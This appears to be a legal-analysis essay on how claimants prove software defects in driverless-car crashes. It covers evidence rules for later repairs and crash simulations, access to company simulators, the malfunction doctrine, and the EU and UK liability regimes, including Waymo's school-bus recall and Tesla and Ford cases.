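The jury may never hear about the later version. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use later measures that "would have made an earlier injury or harm less likely to occur" to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule exists mainly because companies might put off repairs if each one counted against them in court. A repair is also weak proof of fault, because careful companies improve products that were already acceptable.

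The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in the case. A child hurt in October 2025 could not use the November update to prove a defect in federal court, but a child hurt the following January could, because the update came before the injury. The rule does not cover the release from before August in either case, which is another reason for a claimant to prefer it.

The rule allows evidence of later measures for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible if the company disputes that. If Waymo's expert testified that no software available in October could have handled the scene, the claimant could cite the November release in response. A well-advised company will therefore concede that the change was feasible and argue that the old design was reasonable without it.

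An expert can also propose the same change independently and test it without telling the jury that the company adopted it. The claimant can usually get the later software from the company before trial, because a court can order disclosure of evidence even if it wouldn't be admissible.

Many federal courts hold that the rule doesn't cover a company's own investigation of an accident, because an analysis doesn't prevent anything by itself. On that reasoning, a company's replay of the crash with the original software should be admissible. A replay with the repaired software is harder to classify because, although it is also an analysis, its purpose is to show what the repair would have done.

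Many injury claims stay in state court, where the state's own rules apply. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that California's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability. The manufacturer had changed a gearbox from aluminium to iron after the accident. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a product unimproved, and risk many more lawsuits, just because the improvement could be used as evidence against it. That reasoning could also apply to a company that runs thousands of identical driverless cars.

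Courts disagree about whether the rule excludes recalls. Some treat them like other repairs, while others admit measures that the government forced on the company, because excluding those would not encourage anyone to act voluntarily. Waymo called its recall voluntary, but federal law requires a recall once a manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect, and NHTSA was already pressing the company. On 24 November 2025, a NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving during school-run hours and whether it had an appropriate fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo decided on the recall eight days later.

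Even if the judge admits the recall as evidence, it proves only part of the case. Every car running the recalled release had the fault, but the claimant would still have to show that the fault caused this car to drive on, and Waymo's explanation does not cover at least seven of the Austin violations.

### Can a safer fleet still be defective?

Waymo's latest comparison covers more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company found its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

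In a comment on Koopman's article, a reader asks whether it would be worth accepting cars that are worse in a few rare situations if they greatly reduced deaths and injuries overall. This is a strong argument for keeping the cars on the road, and it is close to Geistfeld's proposal to judge a design by the fleet's record. But a good overall record is very little evidence of how the cars handle those rare situations, so they could still be defective there.

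Suppose human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes over some distance, one of which involves passing a stopped school bus. An automated fleet has 180 over the same distance, 82 percent fewer. If the fleet is ten times as likely as human drivers to injure someone while passing a stopped school bus, ten of its 180 crashes are of that kind. Eliminating those ten would change the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82 percent to 83 percent.

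The factor of ten comes from Koopman's rough estimate that Waymo's record of school-bus violations was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour that led to its recall, so the injury figures don't reflect that behaviour.

Waymo can reply that human drivers often break this law too. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin recorded thousands of violations in the school year, the vast majority by human drivers, and Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before it decided on the recall. Those thousands can't be compared directly with Waymo's 24, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars. A fair comparison would count violations per encounter with a stopped bus, which is why NHTSA's question about encounters matters. Koopman adds that only two percent of the drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again. Waymo, by contrast,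 received repeated notices, and it could correct every car at once.

The fleet figures also mix many versions of the software. The faulty release was in broad use for nine weeks, or about 18 million miles at two million miles a week, which is less than seven percent of the total. Koopman argues that either the behaviour was new that autumn, so Waymo's earlier safe miles came from different software and failed to predict it, or it was old and Waymo had missed it or left it alone. The filing supports the first explanation for the 12 citations and leaves the second open for the rest.

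A good record is still relevant in court. It can make punitive damages harder to justify. It also makes carelessness in the crash itself a little less likely before anyone has looked at the details, much as a surgeon's low death rate does in a case about one operation.

### Rules that change after each crash

Fodouop proposes that NHTSA reconstruct every crash from logs and simulation and revise its standards in response. One company's failure would then become a test for all companies. After the Atlanta incident, for example, the agency could have built a set of scenes with stopped buses and required every driverless system to pass it. Koopman similarly suggests a federal standard with tests for school buses, red lights, crosswalks and railway crossings. Without one, he says, Waymo may keep what it learns from its mistakes secret.

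Such tests would also help courts. If a company's software had failed a published test before the crash, the company could hardly argue that the scene was unforeseeable. Because the test would predate the injury, the result would not be open to a hindsight objection or to exclusion under Rule 407.

The school-bus cases also show how hard this would be. A system that reacts only to crashes would have missed them, because no car hit anyone. NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 and was still asking 13 months later whether the update had worked, while Waymo needed only weeks to change its software. Companies would train for any published scenes, so the agency would have to keep some of them secret and replace them often. The car in the January incident might have passed a simulation of the software alone, because it stopped for the bus and asked for help, so the test would also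 have to include the person in Michigan who answered the request.

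## When should a court believe a simulation?

In an American jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may see a simulation of the crash, and the jury decides how much to believe it. To decide whether to admit the simulation, federal judges apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show that the testimony, more likely than not, will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

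A December 2023 amendment wrote the "more likely than not" standard into the rule. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as matters for the jury to weigh.

### What the judge looks for

Most courts start assessing reliability with four questions from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a Supreme Court case about a drug's alleged link to birth defects. They ask whether the method has been tested, whether other experts have reviewed it in print, how often it is wrong, and whether specialists generally accept it. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about a burst tyre, the Court extended the judge's duty to assess reliability to engineers' testimony. The four questions are only a guide, and some state courts still look mainly at general acceptance.

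The error rate is the most useful of these for a crash simulation, and the easiest to misstate. Suppose a company stages 100 braking tests on a track, and its simulator correctly predicts in 95 of them whether the car hits the dummy. In 80 of the tests the outcome was obvious, because the car had far more room to stop than it needed or far too little. If all five mistakes were among the other 20 tests, which were close calls, the simulator was wrong in a quarter of the tests that resemble a disputed crash.

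Peer review is weaker evidence than it sounds, because journal reviewers seldom run the software. General acceptance favours older tools. Courts have often accepted programs that calculate skids and impacts, but generative simulators are newer, and Waymo announced its generative world model only in February 2026.

A judge won't usually exclude a simulation just because the other side disputes its inputs. In *Benavides*, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida repeated an older rule that leaving variables out of a test normally makes it less persuasive but not inadmissible. In 2003 a federal appeals court applied the same rule to a computer simulation of airflow around aircraft engine parts. The jury can weigh an expert's choice among several reasonable values for the road's grip, but a judge can exclude a simulation that uses a wet-road value for a dry night because it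 lacks sufficient facts.

The expert also has to understand the tool. In a separate pre-trial order in *Benavides*, Judge Bloom barred Tesla's neuropsychologist from presenting a claimant's personality profile because he had copied it from a computer printout without assessing whether it was valid. An expert who only reads out the results of a company's simulator could face the same objection.

A claimant who loses an expert may lose the case. Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026) describes a New York driver who lost after offering no expert. Judges can be less strict about admitting experts when they decide a case without a jury. Mealey's *Ariz. Federal Judge Says Accident Reconstruction Experts Can Testify In Bench Trial* (2026) reports that one judge let opposing crash experts testify because both met the *Daubert* standard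 and the judge could deal with specific concerns during the trial.

### Animation or simulation?

An animation shows the jury what a witness has concluded by other means, while a simulation calculates an answer from data and equations. In *Commonwealth v. Serge* (2006), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let prosecutors show an animation of a shooting because it only illustrated their experts' testimony. Since December 2024, Federal Rule of Evidence 107 has covered animations used this way as "illustrative aids". They are not evidence, and jurors normally can't take them into the jury room.

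A simulation has to meet a stricter test because it is evidence in its own right. In *Commercial Union v. Boston Edison* (1992), a dispute over steam bills, the highest court in Massachusetts set out conditions for admitting a simulation as evidence. The computer must work properly, scientists in the relevant field must generally accept the program, and the inputs and equations must be sufficiently complete and accurate. The other side must receive those inputs and equations so that it can challenge them.

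The earlier case of *Perma Research v. Singer* (1976), a contract dispute about an anti-skid device for cars, shows why disclosure matters. Perma's experts relied on a computer simulation to show that engineers could have perfected the device, but they resisted handing over the program. A federal appeals court upheld the judgment for Perma, though it said it would have been better to give Singer the underlying data and theorems before trial. A dissenting judge objected that Singer could not properly cross-examine the experts on results it had no means of checking.

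Evidence from an automated car can be hard to classify. Tesla's augmented video displays what the software registered, so the main issue is whether the display is accurate. Open-loop replay is closer to a laboratory test. A generative world model calculates a scene that jurors could easily mistake for film of the crash. A party might call such a scene an illustration to avoid the stricter test for simulations. The judge can check by asking whether the expert reached the conclusion before making the scene. If the expert drew the conclusion from the scene, the scene is a simulation.

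### The closest ruling so far

A search found no rulings from 2025 or 2026 that admitted or excluded a computer simulation of a crash involving automated driving or driver assistance. The closest is the *Benavides* decision on Tesla's track tests, which used real cars.

Tesla argued that most of its tests didn't have to resemble the crash closely because they only showed what the technology of 2019 could do. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida disagreed. It required every test to be "substantially similar" to the crash, because Tesla wanted jurors to conclude from each one that no car of that year could have avoided the crash. A company that offers simulations of typical scenes for the same purpose would probably have to meet the same requirement.

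In the most elaborate tests, a robot drove each car towards a black 2010 Tahoe behind a row of road signs. A red light flashed with the timing that McGee's own cameras had recorded. But the test cars' driver-assistance features were off, so the tests fairly reproduced the crash only if McGee had overridden Autopilot, which the parties disputed. The judge admitted the tests, left that dispute to the jury and said she would probably tell jurors about the difference. A simulation that tests only one side's version of a disputed fact is harder to excuse, because running the other version is usually easy.

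### Proposed Rule 707

The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules has been considering a new rule for AI output that a party offers without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025, with the Justice Department dissenting, to publish a proposed Rule 707 for public comment until February 2026. The rule would apply Rule 702's requirements to any output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it.

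At its May 2026 meeting, the committee narrowed the rule from "machine-generated" evidence to artificial intelligence. It also added a requirement to notify the other side and a presumption that the party needs an expert after all, but decided not to publish the new version yet. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

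The committee planned a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the rulemaking.

The delay matters little for most crash simulations, because an expert will present them. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that experts must already show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026). He thinks the gap is in the rules for testimony from other witnesses.

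In a crash case, a police officer might read from the car's log that a pedestrian was 40 metres away. The log is a record of what the software registered, but using it to prove where the pedestrian really was means relying on a neural network's estimate, and the officer can't say how often such estimates are wrong.

The draft's explanatory note would be useful to judges even if the rule never takes effect. According to Furman, the points it covers include whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find the result unreliable, unless an expert can describe the training and point to evidence such as validation studies showing a low error rate. A generative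 world model would probably need that exception.

### Evidence from the NTSB

A claimant who has no simulation can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's report on the crash instead. Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the US Code bars the use of any part of a Board report in a suit for damages arising from a matter mentioned in the report. This keeps the Board's view of the cause from replacing the jury's.

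Under the NTSB's regulations, the ban covers reports containing the Board's own conclusions but not its investigators' factual reports. In a suit over the Tempe crash, jurors could not have seen the Board's finding of probable cause. But the claimant could probably have used the investigators' *Vehicle Automation Report*, including its account of Uber's rerun, subject to the ordinary hearsay rules. Investigators can also testify, normally in a deposition, about facts they observed but not about their opinion of the cause. The claimant's expert can use the measurements and recorded data in the factual reports to reach an independent conclusion.

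The ban doesn't cover reports on other crashes, and the claimants' experts in *Benavides* drew on NTSB investigations of earlier Tesla crashes. In the same *Benavides* order, the court also limited police evidence by applying a Florida privilege that protects what people involved in a crash tell the police for the crash report, but it let the officers describe what they had seen.

### What makes a simulation believable

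A simulation should first reproduce the recorded crash with the original software, but a match proves little if the analyst adjusted the inputs to get it. With five adjustable values, countless combinations can produce the right impact speed, and most of them are wrong. A better test is to keep those values fixed and check whether the simulator predicts other hard stops by the same car.

A simulator can reproduce a crash and still be wrong about what would have happened if the car had acted differently. Physical tests are the best evidence of whether those predictions are right. An engineer can record the simulator's predictions for several speeds, then drive the same model of car at a soft dummy on a track at those speeds, in light similar to that of the crash. The dummy may look quite unlike a child to a neural network, so the engineer should also compare what the software detected on the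 track with what it detected in the simulation.

The expert should then give a plausible range for each uncertain input and report results across all the ranges, not just for one preferred set of values.

### How two honest experts can disagree

In an invented example, a car is travelling at 25 mph (11.2 m/s) when a pedestrian steps out and stays in its path. The claimant says that a better driving policy would have stopped in time. The distance that policy needs is:

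speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × friction × 9.8)

The delay runs from the moment she becomes visible until the brakes take full effect. The distance available is the car's speed multiplied by the time it would have taken to reach her without braking. Two experts choose slightly different values:

| Input | Claimant's expert | Company's expert | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction between tyres and road | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.1 m |
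| Delay | 0.5 s | 0.6 s | 1.1 m |
| Time to reach her without braking | 1.4 s | 1.3 s | 1.1 m |
| **Distance available** | 15.6 m | 14.5 m | |
| **Distance needed** | 13.5 m | 15.8 m | |
| **Result** | Stops 2.1 m short | Hits her at about 9 mph | |

The experts could both be honest, since both friction values are reasonable for dry asphalt and a tenth of a second is only three frames of ordinary video. If the claimant's expert accepts any one of the other side's values, the car still stops in time, but with any two it hits her at about 3 mph.

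The car stops in four of the eight combinations of the two experts' values, which use only the ends of each range. If those eight are weighted equally, the claimant loses, because an even chance is not enough. If every value in between is equally likely, the car stops in about three quarters of cases, which would be enough. The experts therefore have to justify how likely each value is as well as the range itself.

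They can also narrow the ranges. A braking test at the site would give a better figure for friction, and synchronised video might establish when she became visible. Someone has to run the software to measure its delay.

### Only the company can run it

To test the policy that crashed, an outside expert needs its software and weights, and usually the company's simulator, which may run only on the company's servers.

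This also gives the company control over which results the court sees. Before a trial, it can run hundreds of simulations using consultants who will never testify, and federal procedure generally protects their work from disclosure. If the car hits the pedestrian in 49 versions and misses her in one, the company could give its testifying expert only that one. The expert's report would then be badly misleading even if every number in it were correct.

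Disputes about faked recordings could add to the company's advantage. The evidence committee is also working on a draft Rule 901(c) for recordings that one side says generative AI has fabricated. The challenger would need some evidence of fabrication before the other side had to prove the recording authentic. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that most of the warning signs suggested for the draft concern the file's history, such as a missing original or a gap in custody. Brinsa expects courts to rely increasingly on that history. For a crash log, the history normally belongs to the company.

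### Ways to give the other side access

Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets one party ask to inspect or test things the other holds, so a judge could order supervised runs. The claimant's expert would choose the scenes, and the company's engineers would run them on the company's own computers, so the weights would never leave the company. Both sides would keep the full output.

The drawback is that the company learns the expert's theories, while the expert can't easily tell whether a hidden setting has affected the result. One safeguard is to include a scene with a known outcome, such as a track test whose results the engineers haven't seen.

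A judge can also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706. This would suit a technical dispute over a simulator's accuracy better than an argument about how fast a car should pass a school. But judges seldom do this, and it may be hard to find someone who knows these systems well and has never worked for a manufacturer. Jurors may also defer too readily to an expert the judge chose.

Escrow would protect against the loss of the software. In *Benavides*, the claimants were lucky that the police had kept the car's computers for years. Under escrow, the company would deposit a frozen copy of the software, maps and simulator with an independent custodian soon after a serious crash. But a stored copy is useless if it needs the company's servers and staff to run, so the custodian should check that the copy reproduces the crash without them before accepting it.

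A test plan would probably do the most good for the least money, provided the parties agree on it before anyone sees the results. The plan would specify the software versions, the range of each input, the number of runs and what counts as avoiding the crash. Both sides would have to report every run, including any they had already done privately. In the example above, the experts would have had to agree on a friction value or show the results for both values.

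Either side may refuse to agree to a plan if it expects to lose. The judge has some leverage over a company that wants to use its own simulation at trial, because she can exclude the simulation unless the claimant's expert gets a fair chance to test it. *Commercial Union* and the draft note to Rule 707 both support such a condition.

Manufacturers object that their weights and simulators are among their most valuable secrets. They are, but courts already handle similar secrets in patent cases, where experts often inspect source code on an isolated computer under strict confidentiality orders. Supervised simulation runs would reveal less than those inspections do.

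Manufacturers can also object that an expert who tries enough scenes will eventually find a failure in any policy. This is a good reason to limit the tests to the crash and an agreed set of variations. A weaker objection is that companies will simulate fewer crashes if the results can reach a court. Companies need those simulations to improve their software, and NHTSA can demand the results anyway, as it did from Waymo after the Santa Monica crash.

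The cost is harder to deal with. Supervised runs could take weeks of work by engineers and experts on both sides. That may be reasonable after a death, but for minor injuries like those in Santa Monica it could easily cost more than the claim is worth.

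## Who bears the loss when the defect cannot be shown?

Evidence of a defect is sometimes too expensive to obtain or no longer exists. An injured person who can't prove a defect or carelessness normally bears the loss. Some rules soften this by letting a court infer a defect from the accident itself or from a company's failure to produce evidence. Britain goes further for automated vehicles by making an insurer pay before anyone has to prove a defect.

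### A fire in a clothes dryer

The malfunction doctrine lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident, without proof of the specific flaw. Florida's version comes from a case in which Elayne Cassisi left her clothes dryer running while she was out and returned to a burnt house. The dryer was 19 months old and had never needed a repair. Her expert thought the fire had started inside it, probably from an electrical short, but the dryer was too badly damaged for him to identify the fault. He couldn't rule out other causes, such as rats gnawing the wiring.

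In *Cassisi v. Maytag Co* (Ervin, 1981), a Florida appeals court held that the case could still go to a jury. If a product malfunctions during normal operation, jurors may infer that it was defective both at the time of the accident and when it was sold. The inference doesn't formally shift the burden of proof. Maytag could choose to offer no evidence, but it then risked losing. Judge Ervin thought this fair because a manufacturer knows its product better than the buyer does and can more easily produce the technical evidence.

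Under Section 3 of the *Restatement (Third)*, a court may infer a defect if the incident was "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and was not solely the result of other causes. In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, Porter (2026) lists evidence that can support the inference, including similar accidents with the same product and expert testimony that rules out other explanations.

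States differ on the details. Justice Hecht wrote in a concurring opinion in *Ford Motor Company v. Jack Ridgway and Linda Ridgway* that section 3 does not accurately restate Texas law, although Texas allows circumstantial proof of a defect in some cases. A claimant in Austin or Katy may therefore find it harder to prove a defect than a claimant in Florida.

### A parked fire engine and a running child

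Suppose a driverless taxi drives into a fire engine parked in its lane, in daylight and in plain view. A claimant could hardly have a stronger case for inferring a defect, because cars that work properly don't do this and the log can show that the brakes and steering responded correctly to every command.

The absence of a driver also helps the claimant. Ervin said that a car that leaves the road under its driver's control may not support as generous an inference of defect as a self-operating product, such as a dryer or television. A driverless taxi is more like the dryer in this respect. With driver assistance, the claimant must first address the possibility that the person caused the crash, as the claimants in *Benavides* had to do because McGee's foot was on the accelerator.

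Another advantage of software over mechanical parts is that it doesn't wear out. In *Beauregard v. Continental Tire North America, Inc* (Hill, 2011), a federal appeals court declined to infer a defect in a tyre that was more than eleven years old. The tyre had been punctured, it was the wrong size for the vehicle, and nobody knew how its earlier owners had treated it. If the digital fingerprint of a policy's weights matches the official release, the company can't claim that something in the car's later history changed them, though it could still blame a dirty or misaligned sensor.

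The company's best legal argument is that the court would be inferring a type of defect the car doesn't have. Ervin wrote in a footnote that when the only evidence is a malfunction, the court will infer a defect of construction, not design, because manufacturers don't ordinarily intend their products to malfunction. But a learned policy's flaw is usually in every copy, and Florida law treats such a flaw as a design defect.

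But the same opinion quotes an earlier decision saying that some failures can never involve a reasonable risk, whether design or manufacture caused them. One example is a new car whose steering makes it swerve off the road. Section 3 also refers simply to a "product defect", without specifying a kind. It would be very odd for a court to refuse the inference for the fire engine crash on the ground that every taxi in the fleet would have hit the engine.

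The company might also call the failure a known risk. Faegre Drinker's *A Bridge Too Far* (2021) describes a court rejecting the malfunction theory on that ground. Every detection network misses some objects, so a company could publish its error rate and argue that a miss doesn't prove a defect. That defence is reasonable for a medical device, because patients accept a known risk in return for treatment. It is much weaker against someone standing beside the fire engine, both because that person never accepted the risk and because a known rate of failing to detect large stationary objects may still be unacceptable.

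The inference is weak when a child runs out from behind a parked SUV, because sound cars and good drivers also hit children this way. An invented example shows how much the kind of accident matters. Ten companies' cars drive the same distance. Nine companies have sound driving policies and one has a defective one.

| | Hits a large parked vehicle in plain view | Hits a child who runs out |
|---|---|---|
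| Crashes by the nine sound policies | 9 | 90 |
| Crashes by the defective policy | 100 | 20 |
| Crashes it would have had if sound | 1 | 10 |
| Share of all crashes due to the defect | 99 of 109 (91%) | 10 of 110 (9%) |

If we know only that a car hit a parked vehicle, we can be fairly confident that a defect was responsible. If the car hit a running child, a defect is an unlikely explanation, even though the defective policy hits twice as many children as each sound policy. The claimant in the second case therefore needs replays and counterfactual tests, and cannot rely on the malfunction doctrine instead.

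A claimant might even lose the inference if the software is treated as a driver instead of a product, as Koopman and Widen propose. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that a Florida appeals panel ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist whose bike had tipped over and injured his passenger. The trial judge had wrongly told jurors they could infer the motorcyclist's negligence unless he proved otherwise.

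### The $103 million verdict against Ford

On 31 July 2026 a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million verdict that rested on the *Cassisi* inference (Claims Journal, *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, 2026). Robert Hetsler's 2016 Ford Mustang had exploded in 2017, and he was severely burned and lost his hands. He remembered little of the explosion. He first said he had been asleep in the parked car with the engine idling, but later said he had been driving.

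No expert established the cause of the fire. One theory was that leaking brake fluid had ignited. Ford's lawyers suggested at one point that Hetsler had been smoking. Roush Performance had supercharged the car before a Ford dealership sold it. Hetsler settled with Roush and the dealer in 2022, and a jury found against Ford in 2024.

In *Ford Motor Company v. Robert Hetsler* (2025), Florida's Fifth District Court of Appeal upheld the verdict without a written opinion. Ford asked the court to write one because it wanted to take the case to the Florida Supreme Court. It complained that Florida's courts had stretched the inference far beyond what was fair.

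The explanation did little to help Ford. Judge Eric Eisnaugle wrote that the company had offered no standard for deciding where the inference should stop, and had acknowledged only its own interests. The experts, including Ford's, had testified that Roush modified none of the relevant brake parts, but Ford had also told the court that Roush's changes rerouted parts through the braking system.

The ruling is narrow despite the large verdict. The court expressly did not decide whether the trial judge was right to apply the inference. It held only that Ford's arguments were too poor to show a mistake. Carlton Fields' *Florida Appeals Court Decisions Week of July 27* (2026) lists a separate "dissental", lawyers' slang for a dissent from a refusal to rehear a case, so the judges were apparently not unanimous. The Florida Supreme Court may still narrow the doctrine.

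For now, a Florida claimant can reach a jury without identifying the flaw. Ford also implied that the inference should cover only self-operating products, such as washing machines. Florida courts have applied it to vehicles for decades, and even if they accepted Ford's limit, a claimant would have a good argument that a driverless taxi is self-operating.

The analogy with software has other limits. Jurors don't need an expert to tell them that a car shouldn't explode, but many driving decisions are hard to judge without knowing what the car could detect. Investigators also couldn't identify a cause in the Mustang case, whereas after a software failure the company will usually still have an exact copy of the product.

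### When the product is still there

That exact copy could count against the claimant. In September 2016 Millentine Coates crashed her 2002 Ford Explorer into a hillside in the US Virgin Islands. She said the airbags had gone off by themselves and made her lose control. The airbag control module should have recorded the deployment and the crash, but it recorded neither, and nobody could explain why.

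Coates's expert found old fault codes in the module and called them "suspicious". He proposed taking the module apart to find out what they meant, and finding and testing a missing crash sensor, but nobody did either. In August 2026 Judge Porter, writing for a federal appeals court, held that Coates could not use section 3 when the product was still available and she had not finished inspecting it. Her evidence would have been too weak anyway, since the car was 14 years old and had been through earlier collisions and major repairs.

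Courts are split on whether the product must be lost or destroyed before a claimant can rely on an inference of a defect. If others follow *Coates*, a claimant who could have run a crashed car's software under supervision, but didn't, may lose the inference. People with small claims, who most need the inference, would then benefit least from it because they can't afford the runs.

This has two good answers. First, a Connecticut decision that Porter cites limits the theory to products that are "unavailable or inaccessible", and weights on a company's private server are inaccessible until the company or a judge lets somebody test them. Second, a claimant may run every sensible test and still be unable to say what is wrong with a neural network, which is quite different from leaving the module unopened. Ervin's opinion supports such a claimant, since it says the inference does not depend on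 the product being lost or destroyed.

### Lost data and withheld data

American courts expect a company to preserve evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. A death or serious injury should be enough to start that duty immediately. After a minor collision, it is less clear when the duty starts, and routine deletion may remove the log before the injured person finds a lawyer. The lawyer's first letter should therefore ask the company to keep the car's computers, any copy of the log on its servers, the exact software release and map, and the messages from remote staff. Claimants also have a duty to preserve evidence, and one who lets a wrecked car be scrapped may lose the right to rely on the malfunction doctrine, which is meant for people who lack evidence through no fault of their own.

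Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies to lost electronic data if the company should have preserved the data for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and can't restore or replace it from elsewhere. If the loss harms the claimant's case, the judge can order measures to repair that harm, such as letting jurors hear evidence about the loss.

An adverse inference is a stronger measure, in which the judge tells jurors that they may, or must, assume that the missing data would have hurt the company. Under Rule 37(e), a judge can order this only after finding that the company intended to deprive the other side of the data, so even serious carelessness is not enough. Tesla's missing snapshot in *Benavides* would not have justified an adverse inference, both because an expert recovered the data and because the judge found only negligence.

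Intent is hard to prove when the evidence of it is in the company's own deletion systems. Some state courts do not require proof of intent. In *Pegasus Aviation v. Varig Logistica* (2015), New York's highest court allowed an adverse inference when a party negligently loses evidence, if the other side shows that the evidence was relevant to its case.

If a company still has the data and defies a court order to produce it, Rule 37(b) applies instead. The judge can then treat disputed facts as established, for example that the car detected the pedestrian three seconds before impact. The claimant has to know enough to get that order, which is difficult when the company wrongly believes that the data never existed.

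Neither rule helps if the car never recorded the data, because both apply only to data that the company lost or withheld. In this respect, a company that records only the legal minimum is safer in court than one that records a lot and looks after it badly. Even if jurors draw an adverse inference and assume that a lost video showed the child in plain view, the claimant may still need an expert to show that a practicable change to the software would have saved the child.

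### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

The European Union's new product liability directive makes it much riskier to withhold evidence. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has available, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable form, which could mean a readable timeline instead of several terabytes of raw logs.

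The company can ask the court to protect its trade secrets. According to Mondaq's *Defective by Design*, a court can restrict access to documents, limit who attends hearings or allow redacted material. Article 9 also lets a manufacturer obtain evidence from the claimant, such as dashcam footage, if the manufacturer shows a need for it.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but then creates several presumptions. The court must presume that the product was defective if any of these conditions is met:

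- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that Article 9 requires.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against this kind of harm.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm, in reasonably foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances.

Unlike Rule 37(e), the presumption for failing to disclose does not require bad intent. Tesla's snapshot was on its servers all along, so a European court could have found that it was at the company's disposal even while staff were failing to find it. It is less clear whether the presumption applies to data that a company has destroyed, because that data is no longer at its disposal. Excusing the company for that reason would reward it for deleting the log quickly.

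The second condition could give simulation a new use. UN Regulation 157 does not allow a lane-keeping system to cause a collision that a competent and careful driver would have prevented. If a court accepts this as a safety requirement under Article 10, a replay with such a driver in place of the system could establish the presumption of a defect without evidence of an alternative design. A missing log probably would not satisfy this condition, even if the law required the log, because recording rules serve more to explain injuries than to prevent them.

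The taxi hitting the fire engine is an obvious malfunction, but the crash involving the child who runs out is not, so her lawyers would have to rely on another presumption, in Article 10(4). It applies if the claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a defect is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology.

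How much the presumption helps a claimant depends on the country's standard of proof. If "likely" means more probable than not, the presumption adds almost nothing in a court that already uses that standard, because she has to prove the same thing either way. It could help a lot in Germany, where a judge ordinarily has to be fully convinced of a fact.

A court can also presume the causal link in such difficult cases. A separate presumption of causation applies when the product is defective and the harm is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. If a policy fails to detect pedestrians at night and its car hits one at night, the manufacturer would have to show that the crash would have happened anyway. The manufacturer can rebut any of the presumptions and has the software it needs to try.

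The directive also makes it harder for a manufacturer to share the loss with others. Under Article 13, another person's contribution does not reduce what a liable manufacturer owes the victim, though the victim's own fault can. The Florida jury made Tesla pay only 33 percent of the compensation because it blamed McGee for the rest. Under the directive, a manufacturer in Tesla's position would have to pay McGee's share too and then try to recover it from him.

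The old directive still governs products released before 9 December 2026, so most cars on European roads will remain under it for years. (The new directive originally covered products released "after 9 December", which left products released on that day under neither directive. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.) Since the new directive counts software as a product, a claimant injured by an older car might argue that an update released in 2027 is a separate product covered by the new directive.

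If a member state misses the 9 December deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person there generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the state may owe compensation for being late.

### Making the insurer pay first

Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is meant to keep injured people out of these disputes. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the people injured, who don't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, which may include the manufacturer.

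This means the injured person may need only a simple record of who was in control, even if it can't show why the policy acted as it did. Any argument over replays is then between an insurer and a manufacturer, and both can afford experts. An insurer that sees twenty similar crashes can also spread the cost of one good investigation across them.

The Act doesn't remove every argument. *AI evidence and the future of motor vehicle accident disputes* (Pattinson, Tekkesinoglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a car driving itself on a rainy day that hits a bollard as it approaches roadworks, where its system was not meant to operate. The insurer might say that the car wasn't driving itself or wasn't at fault, or blame the person on board. If the insurer refuses to pay, that person has to go to court and may have to show that the car drove less safely than a careful and competent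 human, which still requires a reference driver.

Insurers can also reduce a payment if the injured person was partly to blame, and limit their liability if the insured person failed to install an update or altered the software without permission. Pattinson and colleagues point out that an owner might not notice that an automatic update had failed.

Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective goods, but Pattinson and colleagues think that AI falls outside its definition of a product. If so, a claimant who wants to sue over the AI itself would have to prove negligence. An insurer trying to recover what it paid out under the insurance scheme could face the same problem, and might bear losses that a defective driving policy caused.

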